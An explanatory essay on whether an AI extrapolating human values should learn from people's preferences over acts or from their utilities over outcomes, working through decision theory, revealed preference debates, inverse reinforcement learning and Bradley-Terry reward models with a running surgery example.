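# Preferences over Acts and Utilities over Outcomes as Data for Extrapolating Human Values

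## The question and the ideas it rests on

In the early literature on AI safety, a friendly AI is a very capable AI system that acts for the good of the people it affects. The best-known proposal for such a system's goal, from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that it should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An AI that followed this plan would have to start by learning from evidence what people value now.

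Two kinds of evidence can show what people value. One is their preferences among courses of action, which they show by choosing or by saying what they prefer. The other is how much they value the results of what they do, which they can report in ratings or in answers about how well their lives are going. The two are closely related, since people mostly do what they expect to bring about results they value. But what people do also depends on their beliefs, which may be false. A driver who takes a wrong turn, for example, does not value being lost. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of evidence to treat as basic, and economists and psychologists disagree about which kind anyone can measure. Engineers who train AI systems on human choices and ratings now face a version of the same problem.

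### Acts, states and outcomes

The vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of how people choose, and should choose, when they are unsure what will happen. Suppose Ana has a chronic illness. Her doctor offers her surgery or medication, and she chooses the medication.

An act is an option that a person can choose, such as surgery or medication. Its results may depend on facts the person does not know, such as whether surgery would work on Ana. A state is a way the world may be that the person does not control and that helps determine what an act leads to. In Ana's case there are two states, one in which surgery would work and one in which it would not. An outcome is what results from an act in a given state. Surgery leads to full recovery if it works and to a failed operation if it does not. Medication leads to a tolerable life with the illness under control in either state.

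In this scheme, an act is a function that pairs each state with an outcome. Schwarz (2019), in *Objects of revealed preference*, gives the example of an apple that may be made of wax. Taking it leads to having an apple in the states where it is real, and to having a lump of wax in the states where it is wax. The probabilities of the states represent the taker's uncertainty. Schwarz then asks how an observer who sees somebody pick an apple over a banana can know which function to write down. The observer can see which fruit the person picks, but not what the person thought would result from picking it.

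A probability measures how strongly a person believes that a state holds, from 0 for certainty that it does not to 1 for certainty that it does. These are the person's own beliefs and they can be wrong. The true chance that Ana's surgery would succeed is 0.9, whatever she may think. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Say that full recovery is worth 100 to Ana and failed surgery 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability of the state that leads to it:

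$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an act, $s$ runs over the states, $P(s)$ is the person's probability for state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of the outcome that act $a$ has in state $s$. This simple form of the formula assumes that choosing an act does not change how probable the states are. If Ana gives success a probability of $p$, the expected utility of surgery for her is $100p + 0(1-p) = 100p$.

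According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox rule is that people ought to prefer the option "with greatest expected desirability or value", judged by their own values. Anyone who uses this rule to infer Ana's values from her behaviour must also assume that she more or less follows it.

The ends of a utility scale, such as 0 and 100, are arbitrary, but the positions between them are not. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to find these positions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chances until the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok are equally attractive. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok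 is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The two scales carry the same information, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. On this method, Ana values life on medication at 60 if she is indifferent between that life and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of full recovery and a 40 per cent chance of the outcome of failed surgery.

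The method derives a number for an outcome from preferences between gambles, and accepting a gamble is an act. Whether the number describes anything beyond the choices used to derive it depends on what a preference is. One view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports is popular among economists, is that preferences merely represent what people choose or are disposed to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a judgement that explains the choices. Utility can likewise be a shorthand for a pattern of choices or a quantity in somebody's mind. Outcome utility, in the sense that matters for what an AI should learn, is the quantity in the mind. Outcome-value data are the evidence for it other than choices, such as ratings, reports of well-being and perhaps brain measurements.

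### Acts or outcomes, rankings or numbers

Data about human values can differ in what the person is valuing, an act or an outcome, and in form, a ranking or a set of numbers. All four combinations occur, so using "preferences" for the data about acts and "utilities" for the data about outcomes conflates two distinctions.

When Ana refuses surgery, she ranks one act, taking medication, above another, having the operation. If she tells her doctor that her willingness to have the operation is four out of ten, she puts a number on an act. If she says that she would rather be cured than live on medication, and rather live on medication than go through a failed operation, she ranks outcomes without numbers. The figures 100, 60 and 0 put numbers on those same outcomes.

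The difference between rankings and numbers matters when there is risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with two gambles, each offering an even chance of either of two prizes. The prizes have utilities of 2 and 4 in the first gamble and 0 and 5 in the second, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers represent only a ranking, the 5 could just as well be a 10, because the order of the four prizes would be the same. The second gamble would then have the higher average, 5 against 3. Similarly, an AI that knew only Ana's ranking of the three outcomes and that surgery succeeds nine times in ten could not tell which treatment suits her. A medicated life would rank between failure and recovery whether it was worth 60 or 95, but surgery would be the better choice at 60 and medication at 95.

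So an objection to act preferences may really be an objection to rankings, and better questions about acts could address it. An argument for outcome utilities may likewise depend on having useful numbers, which ratings of outcomes may or may not provide.

### Friendly AI and extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) set out what he thought a friendly AI should be for. He published the paper at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One danger he saw was an AI whose goal only resembles what people care about. For example, he warned that a system trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

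Yudkowsky's alternative begins with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not help him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is to have box B, since he wanted the diamond and chose A only because he guessed wrong. Extrapolation means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, better reasoning or more reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal that an AI should act on what the extrapolated wishes of humanity agree on. Yudkowsky describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together.

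Fred's case shows why extrapolation needs beliefs and values as separate items. The AI corrects his belief about where the diamond is ($P$), keeps his desire for the diamond ($u$), and recomputes which act ranks highest, arriving at box B. An AI that knew only that Fred prefers box A to box B could not do this, even if it knew where the diamond was, because it would not know the belief and desire behind his preference.

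Extrapolation can also override some of a person's desires. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. This requires letting a desire that Fred holds dearer override another, rather than just correcting a fact. Fred's decision and his stated reason are both misleading guides to his volition, which may be why Yudkowsky supposes that the AI could work from a complete readout of a person's brain state, or at least from an approximate model of the mind. He calls a person's actual decision "ground zero", the point from which one measures how far an extrapolation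 has travelled.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea on a reference site about AI alignment, lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge along with some self-control. In its simplest example, which needs only more knowledge, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade. CEV as a whole is far more demanding, and Arbital reserves it for later attempts by developers who are already very confident that they can give an advanced AI a complicated goal.

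The difference between rankings and numbers also matters more for CEV because it has to combine the wishes of many people. Yudkowsky does not want a majority vote, and a strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might override a faint, muddled one in 60 per cent. To apply that rule, an AI must know how strongly people want things on a scale that means the same for each of them, which lotteries do not provide. Two people may both place Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff even though, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other thinks it the best of a bad lot.

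Writing on CEV already uses both kinds of evidence, with little discussion of how they relate. One example on Arbital is a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so that no utility function fits. One suggestion for helping the diner is to serve whatever they would pick with all three on offer at once, which relies on evidence about an act. Another is to find out from the diner's neurotransmitters which slice they would enjoy most, which relies on evidence about an outcome. Both are on a list of reasonable answers, but the list gives no way to choose between them if they disagree.

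### A short exchange on LessWrong

The choice between the two kinds of data came up in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In about 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that had published Yudkowsky's paper, wrote *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, a post about the philosopher Martin Peterson. Standard theory begins with a person's preferences over risky acts and shows that, if they obey certain axioms, one can describe the person as maximising expected utility. Peterson begins with probabilities and utilities and derives the preferences over acts from them. He calls his approach ex ante and the standard one ex post. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) also describes these two starting points and defends a version of the one it calls naive, which takes probabilities and utilities as given.

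Muehlhauser liked the ex ante approach because it seemed to offer guidance about what to do. A commenter doubted that it would give a friendly AI more guidance than the rival approach. The commenter wrote that people's preferences over acts "seem easier to observe" than their internal utilities over outcomes, and that extrapolation might use both kinds of data. Muehlhauser replied that for the moment he was thinking only of guidance for humans. Someone who can already state preferences over acts knows what to do and gets no direct advice from a theory that starts from those preferences. He wanted to start from his values and beliefs and use the theory to work out how to act.

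The whole exchange is a few sentences on each side, and neither writer says what it takes to observe a preference or how an AI should combine the data. Muehlhauser's reason also does not transfer to the AI. Ana gets no advice from her own preference for medication, because she already has it, but a machine trying to find out what she cares about would learn something from it. Another commenter on the post thought the real difficulty was psychological, because beliefs and values do not come ready-made and somebody has to extract them, which decision theory had underestimated the difficulty of doing. The substance therefore has to come from elsewhere, from economists and psychologists who have tried to extract beliefs and values, from philosophers of decision and welfare, and from machine learning.

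### Three explanations of one refusal

Ana's refusal shows how much is left to extract. Full recovery is still worth 100 to her, failed surgery is worth 0, and the true chance of success is 0.9. At least three explanations fit her refusal.

She may have the odds wrong. If she believes that surgery succeeds half the time and values the medicated result at 60, surgery is worth $0.5 \times 100 = 50$ to her, so she refuses. Or she may have the odds right but be nearly as happy on medication as she would be cured. If she values the medicated result at 95, surgery is worth $0.9 \times 100 = 90$, and she again refuses. Or she may know the odds and value the medicated result at 60, but dislike being operated on, whether or not the surgery works, perhaps because she dreads the anaesthetic. If that dislike lowers the value of surgery by 40, surgery is worth $90 - 40 = 50$, which is again less than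 60.

| Explanation | Her belief in success | Medicated result | Cost of being operated on | Surgery against medication, as she sees it | The same, once she knows the chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Wrong about the odds | 0.5 | 60 | 0 | 50 against 60: refuses | 90 against 60: accepts |
| (2) Content on medication | 0.9 | 95 | 0 | 90 against 95: refuses | no change: refuses |
| (3) Averse to the operation | 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 50 against 60: refuses | no change: refuses |

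Learning the true odds would change Ana's mind only if she refused surgery because she had them wrong. In that case, she values the medicated result at 60 and does not dread the operation, so she accepts once she thinks the chance of success is above 0.6. If she is instead content on medication, she would need a chance above 0.95. If she is averse to the operation, no chance is high enough, since even certain success is worth $100 - 40 = 60$, which only ties with medication. An AI that acts on what she would want if better informed should therefore favour surgery if she has the odds wrong and medication otherwise, but it cannot tell which case applies from her refusal alone.

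Numbers for the acts would help only partly. If Ana could report exactly how much each treatment is worth to her, the answer "surgery 50, medication 60" would rule out the explanation that she is content on medication. It would not show whether she has misjudged the odds or dreads the operation, because she would give the same numbers in either case. Asking her to value the medicated result would not distinguish these two explanations either, since she would say 60 in both cases.

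Ana's aversion to the operation also blurs the line between acts and outcomes. One can include the 40 in the outcomes, so that recovery through surgery is worth 60 to her and a failed operation −40. The expected utility is still 50, so the prediction of her choice doesn't change. But where the 40 is counted matters to someone collecting data, because if asked how much she would value being healthy again, Ana may well answer 100 without thinking of the operation.

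Her doctor can easily find out whether the odds are the problem by telling her the true figure and asking again. Among human beings, Yudkowsky would let her answer stand, because when a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But he also describes a second Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, who is asked what the code of a friendly AI should look like. This Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he had become. For questions like that, an AI has to predict Fred's reply from whatever it has learned about his beliefs and values, because it cannot just supply the missing fact and wait for him to answer.

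## The case for starting from preferences over acts

An AI that has to predict what Ana would want could follow a long tradition in economics and decision theory and start with what people choose. Her doctor can see which treatment she accepts, but nobody can see how much she values a life on medication. Choices are also plentiful, since people make them all day and many leave records, such as receipts and bookings. And choices are hard to fake without harming oneself. Ana would lose nothing by falsely writing on a questionnaire that she is content with her medication, but if she refused an operation she wanted, she would stay ill.

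According to Schwarz's *Three kinds of preference*, economists like to treat preference as more basic than utility because choices supposedly reveal preferences. The forum writer crazy88 (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, makes the related point that nobody can observe a utility function directly. Somebody has to construct it, for instance by asking a person which of two options they prefer, for many pairs.

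Ana's refusal of surgery fits three different explanations, which seems to count against this approach. Its defenders can reply that one choice is very little evidence, and that enough choices of the right kind would show which explanation is correct. The theories that Peterson calls ex post are detailed versions of this reply.

### A utility scale from gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that people know the chances they face. The acts in their theory are lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a stated chance for each. Gambles between the best and worst outcomes determine the utility of everything in between, as they did for the holiday in Bangkok.

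In Ana's case, the gamble could be an imaginary pill that brings either full recovery or the condition that failed surgery would leave her in, so that her feelings about operations don't affect her answer. A questioner can find the value of 60 she gives to life on medication by varying the pill's chance of working. If she refuses the pill at 50 per cent and accepts it at 70 per cent, the value lies between 50 and 70, and a few more offers narrow it to 60. The same procedure might put a partial recovery at 80.

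We can use these two numbers to predict a choice Ana has not yet been offered. An even chance of full recovery or life on medication has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 60 = 80$, so she should be indifferent between that gamble and a partial recovery. We can check this without using utilities. Ana is indifferent between medication and a 60 per cent chance of full recovery, so we can replace medication with that chance inside the gamble. Her total chance of full recovery is then $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, with a 0.2 chance of the worst outcome, which is the gamble she ranked equal to a partial recovery.

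The swap is legitimate only if Ana's preferences are orderly in certain ways. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility scale of this kind exists exactly when a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
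- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.

Independence permits the swap. In an example from crazy88, someone who prefers an apple to an orange should also prefer a gamble with a 55 per cent chance of an apple, and cholera otherwise, to the same gamble with an orange in place of the apple.

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Peterson, whom crazy88 quotes, imagines someone who prefers novel x to novel y, y to z, and z to x. This person starts with z, swaps it for y, swaps y for x, and then pays a cent to swap x for z. They end up with the book they started with and one cent less, and they would make the same trades again. Continuity can seem less plausible because many people think they would never risk their lives for \$10, though the Stanford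 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a \$10 bill.

If all four conditions hold, any other scale $u'$ that fits the same preferences has the form $u' = a\,u + b$ with $a > 0$, so only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

### Beliefs and values together

Outside casinos, people seldom know the probabilities of outcomes, and Ana may well be wrong about hers. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory that doesn't need to be given these probabilities. It derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences over acts alone.

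Savage infers beliefs from bets. Suppose a scan next month will settle whether surgery would work on Ana. She can choose between two bets with the same prize, one that pays if the scan shows surgery would work and one that pays if it shows surgery would fail. If she takes the first bet, she presumably thinks success is more likely. Savage goes further and defines "more likely" by such preferences between bets.

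An observer can use coin tosses to turn such comparisons into probabilities. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails. If Ana does not mind which sequence her prize depends on, she treats them all as equally likely. Suppose she would rather bet on surgery working than on a group of 511 sequences, but would rather bet on a group of 513 sequences than on surgery working. Her probability that surgery would work is then between 511/1,024 and 513/1,024, which is very close to one half. More tosses would narrow this range. Once events have probabilities, the observer can use gambles on coin tosses as lotteries and derive Ana's utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

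With these extra choices an observer could explain Ana's refusal. If she has the odds wrong, her bets imply a 0.5 probability of success. If she is content on medication, her bets imply a probability of 0.9, but she will not exchange her medication for the pill until the pill is 95 per cent likely to work. If she is averse to the operation, her bets imply 0.9 and she accepts the pill at anything above 60 per cent, yet she still refuses surgery, even though those figures favour it by 90 to 60. Something about the operation itself must explain that refusal, so recovery after an operation needs its own place on the scale.

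Savage's best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, a person's preference between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is. Suppose two plans both keep Ana on medication if the scan shows that surgery would fail. If it shows that surgery would work, one plan is to operate and the other is to keep her on medication. The principle implies that Ana's choice between the plans should not depend on what happens to her if surgery would fail, as long as it is the same under both. Her choice therefore shows whether she prefers surgery or medication, supposing that surgery would work.

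Ana can make that choice before anyone knows the result. If the news would change only her beliefs and not her tastes, her choice indicates what she would want once she knew. Under that assumption, a theory built on choices can address what a better-informed person would prefer, as extrapolation requires.

Savage needs five other axioms. One combines completeness and transitivity. Another is that learning which state holds should not change how a person ranks the outcomes. This forces the theorist to describe outcomes in detail. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", not just "lemonade". Savage also requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person would rather bet on, and that the person not be indifferent between everything. The last axiom is that one can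 divide the states finely enough that adding a terrible outcome in one small part of them would not reverse a preference.

Savage proved that when a person's preferences satisfy all six axioms, only one probability function represents their beliefs and only one utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, represents their desires. If the theorem applied to Ana, an AI with a full record of her preferences over acts could work out her beliefs and desires, then correct her beliefs while keeping her desires. Not every theory in this tradition guarantees a unique probability function. In Richard Jeffrey's, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely.

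The French economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which many real people violate the axioms. Somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$2,400 |
| L2 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 |
| L3 | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$0 |
| L4 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is certain, and L3 to L4, because the extra risk seems small when they will probably get nothing anyway. But L1 and L2 have the same prize on tickets 35–100, and so do L3 and L4. On the remaining tickets, L1 is the same as L3 and L2 is the same as L4. These preferences therefore violate both independence and the sure-thing principle, and no utilities for the three sums of money fit them. Savage thought that the preferences were mistaken. Others redescribe the outcome, arguing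 that getting nothing after turning down a certain \$2,400 is worse than simply getting nothing. This reconciles the preferences with the theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that any pattern of choice could be reconciled with it in the same way.

The amount of data the theorem needs also weakens one of the original attractions of choices, that they are harder to fake than answers to questions. Savage's ordering covers every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody can watch a person choose that act, or watch Ana choose an imaginary pill, so somebody has to ask them what they would choose, and their answers are as easy to fake as any others.

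### Whether choices reveal preferences

Economists who wanted to avoid asking people anything developed a stricter version of the view, called revealed preference theory. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper in which Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of utility, which most economists then considered unmeasurable. Samuelson put conditions on behaviour instead. For example, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another should not buy the second on a day when they could afford the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a slightly stronger condition is enough to derive everything about demand that economists had been deriving from preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use such functions to predict unobserved choices from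 observed ones.

Many economists go further and hold that a preference is only a pattern of choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has been the most persistent critic of this idea. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists had confused a reasonable wish for testable theories with a ban on mentioning subjective states, and that they should abandon the notion of revealed preference. His central objection is that a choice reveals a preference only to an observer who knows what the chooser believes. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a full spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what Sam will eat next.

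The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the fullest reply in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She concedes that economists must take account of beliefs when they describe a person's options, but denies that this damages the theory. On her account, the description has to fit what the person believes about the options and include any perceived feature whose absence would change the choice. Described this way, Sam chose avocado cream over whatever else was on offer. A preference is still a pattern of choice, but between options as the chooser sees them.

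Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues for leaving motives out because they are so varied. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. A theory of consistent choice, she argues, can cover them all without taking sides in those disagreements, and can cover rats and pigeons too. She also doubts that the preferences in economists' models correspond to anything in most people's heads. Suppose someone drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting. To make these choices consistent, a model has to include a preference for coffee on days without important meetings and for tea on days with them. The person may have formed no such preference, and just likes the taste of coffee and sometimes wants to stay calm.

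Beck replies that Thoma's second condition still relies on motives. The meeting belongs in the description of the options and the colour of the cup does not, most naturally because this person cares about staying calm and doesn't care about the cup. To describe the options correctly, an observer therefore has to find out what motivates the person, which is the information Thoma hoped to do without. Beck also imagines an observer who sees the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea correctly summarises every choice so far, but it is a false account of what produces those choices and will wrongly predict coffee on the morning of the next meeting.

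Beck's position seems stronger for an AI that extrapolates, since the AI must predict people in circumstances where nobody has observed them. But the two disagree less than it appears, because Thoma thinks that good explanations mention ordinary desires, such as the desire to stay calm, and that an observer can infer these from a pattern of preferences. This supports starting with act preferences and then looking for the desires behind them.

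Savage's theory offers a different answer to Hausman, because it derives beliefs from choices instead of needing them in advance. It also handles partial beliefs, such as a suspicion that the green paste is wasabi, which Thoma's conditions do not obviously do. But an observer still needs some knowledge of the chooser's mind at the start. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz imagines someone who knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but mixes them up and picks up the petrol. To represent this as a Savage act, an observer must know that the person was choosing something like "the cup on the left", which leads to water in one state and petrol in the other. Similarly, the sure-thing principle is reasonable only when the person thinks the act makes no difference to which state holds, so an observer must know this before deriving the person's other beliefs.

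Hausman's critics and allies also disagree about what the numbers are. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences and beliefs are real but not directly observable, like electrons, and that economists should infer them from their effects as physicists do. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, defends the opposing view, that preferences are patterns of choice, against the objection that such a pattern cannot explain a choice. She argues that we can explain choices by bringing many cases under one pattern, without finding a cause.

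In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) prefers to treat utilities and probabilities as psychologically real when decision theory is used to describe people. He argues that advising people on how to choose, however, requires the reading on which the numbers merely represent preferences. The theorems suggest why. If 60 and 100 were quantities in Ana's mind, we would need to explain why she ought to average them by probability when she could play safe. If they only summarise preferences that obey the axioms, no explanation is needed, because anyone with such preferences already chooses as if by averaging. A friendly AI would have to describe Ana before it could advise or act for her. Okasha's position therefore gives its designers some reason to use choices as evidence about her mind, even if they later reason about what she should do in terms of her preferences alone.

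### Learning from behaviour and comparisons

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave AI researchers a method for working from acts back to values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem round. They started with the behaviour of an expert and looked for a reward function that would make this behaviour the best available. A candidate passes if the expert could never do better by departing from what they actually do:

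$$Q(s, a^*) \ge Q(s, a) \quad \text{for every situation } s \text{ and every alternative act } a$$

Here $a^*$ is the expert's act in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from doing $a$ once and then behaving as the expert does, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Many reward functions pass this test, including one that gives zero to everything. Ng and Russell therefore favoured those that make the expert's act beat the next best by a wide margin while keeping the rewards small. They tried the method on a five-by-five grid, where an agent headed for a rewarded corner and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The rewards they recovered were close to the true ones.

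Hausman's objection also applies to this method. To calculate $Q$, the program needs a model of what each act leads to, and the basic version assumes that the expert acts on the same model. If a driver with an outdated map turns into a dead end, the program will assign a reward to reaching the dead end.

Developers of language models mostly use a simpler kind of data. A person reads two answers that a model has given to the same request and picks the better one. To convert such picks into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

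$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

$P(A \text{ over } B)$ is the probability that a person picks answer $A$ over answer $B$, and $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are their scores. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when $A$ leads by one point, and about 0.88 when it leads by two. If people pick $A$ three times out of four, its lead is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Developers train a second system, called a reward model, to assign the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

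The Bradley-Terry formula allows people to be inconsistent and to disagree with each other, unlike the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Its scores also differ from Ana's 60 because they measure how reliably people pick one thing over another, not how much better it is. Nearly everyone would take £11 over £10, so the formula would give the two very different scores, although the extra £1 hardly matters to anybody.

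Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the method can work with little data. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons between short video clips, which took a person less than an hour to make. Comparisons have since become routine in training chat assistants, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the Bradley-Terry model as the standard basis for reward models. Comparisons are no longer the only source of reward, because a program can often check a mathematical answer or a piece of code. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes using automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models of human preferences for more general requests.

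A person who compares two answers from an AI is ranking two acts by the AI. Suppose Ana asks an assistant whether to have surgery, and it drafts one answer in favour and one against. The person comparing the drafts has usually not seen what either would lead to, and will never learn whether surgery would have worked or how Ana would have felt about it afterwards. Their choice therefore depends on both what they value and their guess about which answer would bring it about. The people who judged the backflips had less need to guess, because they could see the flip in the clip. The person comparing medical answers also loses nothing by choosing badly, whereas Ana has to live with the result if she refuses the operation.

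## What preferences over acts leave undetermined

Nobody will ever have a complete record of what Ana would choose in every situation, but if an AI had one and it still did not determine her values, collecting more choices would not help. A value is identifiable from a kind of data if no rival value would fit an unlimited supply of that data equally well. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have found several ways in which preferences over acts fail to identify beliefs and utilities, even though Savage's earlier theorem seems to make both identifiable.

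Two accounts of Ana's values that agree about everything she does now may disagree about what she would do if she knew more. The common view that two accounts are equally good if they predict the same choices can therefore fail for extrapolation, though it is often right when the aim is to predict or imitate somebody.

### Beliefs and utilities that trade off

Next month, a scan will show whether surgery would work for Ana. She is indifferent between a bet that pays £1,000 if it would work and one that pays £1,000 if it would fail. Savage would conclude that she thinks the two results equally likely, but this follows only if the money is worth the same to her either way. If surgery would fail, she faces years of illness and may need the £1,000 much more. She could then be fairly sure that surgery would work and still be indifferent between the bets, because the less likely prize would be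 worth more to her.

Her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state, and different pairs of numbers have the same product:

| | If surgery would work | If surgery would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, money worth the same in both states | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Success likely, money worth more if surgery would fail | 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |

Economists call a utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome varies with the state in this way. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows how general the problem is. Take any person whose choices fit the probabilities $P$ and the utilities $u$. Pick any other probabilities $Q$ that give every state some chance, and rescale the utilities in each state to compensate:

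$$P(s)\,u(x) = Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(x)\right]$$

Every act has the same expected utility as before, so we can't tell the two accounts apart by observing choices. Savage's axioms exclude state-dependence that changes how someone ranks outcomes, such as liking lemonade better than tea only in hot weather. They allow the kind described here because it multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same positive number, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

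Savage gets a unique probability function by considering only accounts in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this assumption a convention. The axioms do not imply it, and no choice could confirm or refute it.

Baccelli also gives a version of an example from a 1990 paper by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, which shows how much the probabilities depend on the convention. In the example, a dollar and a euro will be worth the same in one state, while in the other a euro will buy two dollars. Someone is indifferent between a small dollar prize that is paid only in the first state and the same prize paid only in the second. If we assume that a dollar has the same value to this person in both states, each state has a probability of one half. But the same person would value a euro prize twice as highly in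 the second state as in the first, so if we assume instead that the euro has a constant value, the probabilities are one third and two thirds.

This makes it harder to explain Ana's refusal from her bets. If her bets imply a 0.5 probability of success, she seems to have the odds wrong, since the true chance is 0.9. But an observer can explain the same bets by assuming that she knows the true chance and multiplying her utilities by 5/9 in the state where surgery would work and by 5 in the state where it would fail.

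| Account of Ana | Her belief in success | If surgery would work: recovery, medication | If surgery would fail: failed operation, medication | Surgery against medication now | The same, at the true chance of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the odds | 0.5 | 100, 60 | 0, 60 | 50 against 60: refuses | 90 against 60: accepts |
| Right about the odds | 0.9 | 55.6, 33.3 | 0, 300 | 50 against 60: refuses | no change: refuses |

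On the second account, Ana cares far more about avoiding an operation that would fail than about having one that would work. We could construct rival accounts like this for anyone. As long as the true probabilities rule out no state, the person already believes them on one of these accounts. So without some assumption about utilities, we couldn't tell from any record of bets that Ana has the odds wrong.

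The rival accounts agree about some better-informed choices. If Ana learned for certain that surgery would work, only the utilities in that state would matter, and rescaling them all together would not change her choice. Fred's diamond is easy for the same reason: the AI knows which box it is in. The accounts also agree about evidence that Ana has already considered. If she has a preference about what to do if her doctor reports a 90 per cent chance of success, that is a preference over acts and belongs in the record. The accounts disagree when the AI replaces her probabilities with its own. An AI extrapolating the hunter-gatherer Fred might have to do that, because he has no plans for evidence he cannot imagine.

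One reply is to choose prizes and events carefully. Ramsey proposed using an event that the person does not care about in itself, such as a coin toss. Baccelli objects that indifference between bets on the event does not show that its two results have equal stakes, since the person with dollars and euros is also indifferent between two bets. To know that the stakes are equal, we need to know something about the person's mind. This is fairly easy with a coin, since hardly anyone needs money more when it lands heads. But the beliefs that matter for Ana's treatment are about her health, which affects what almost everything is worth to her.

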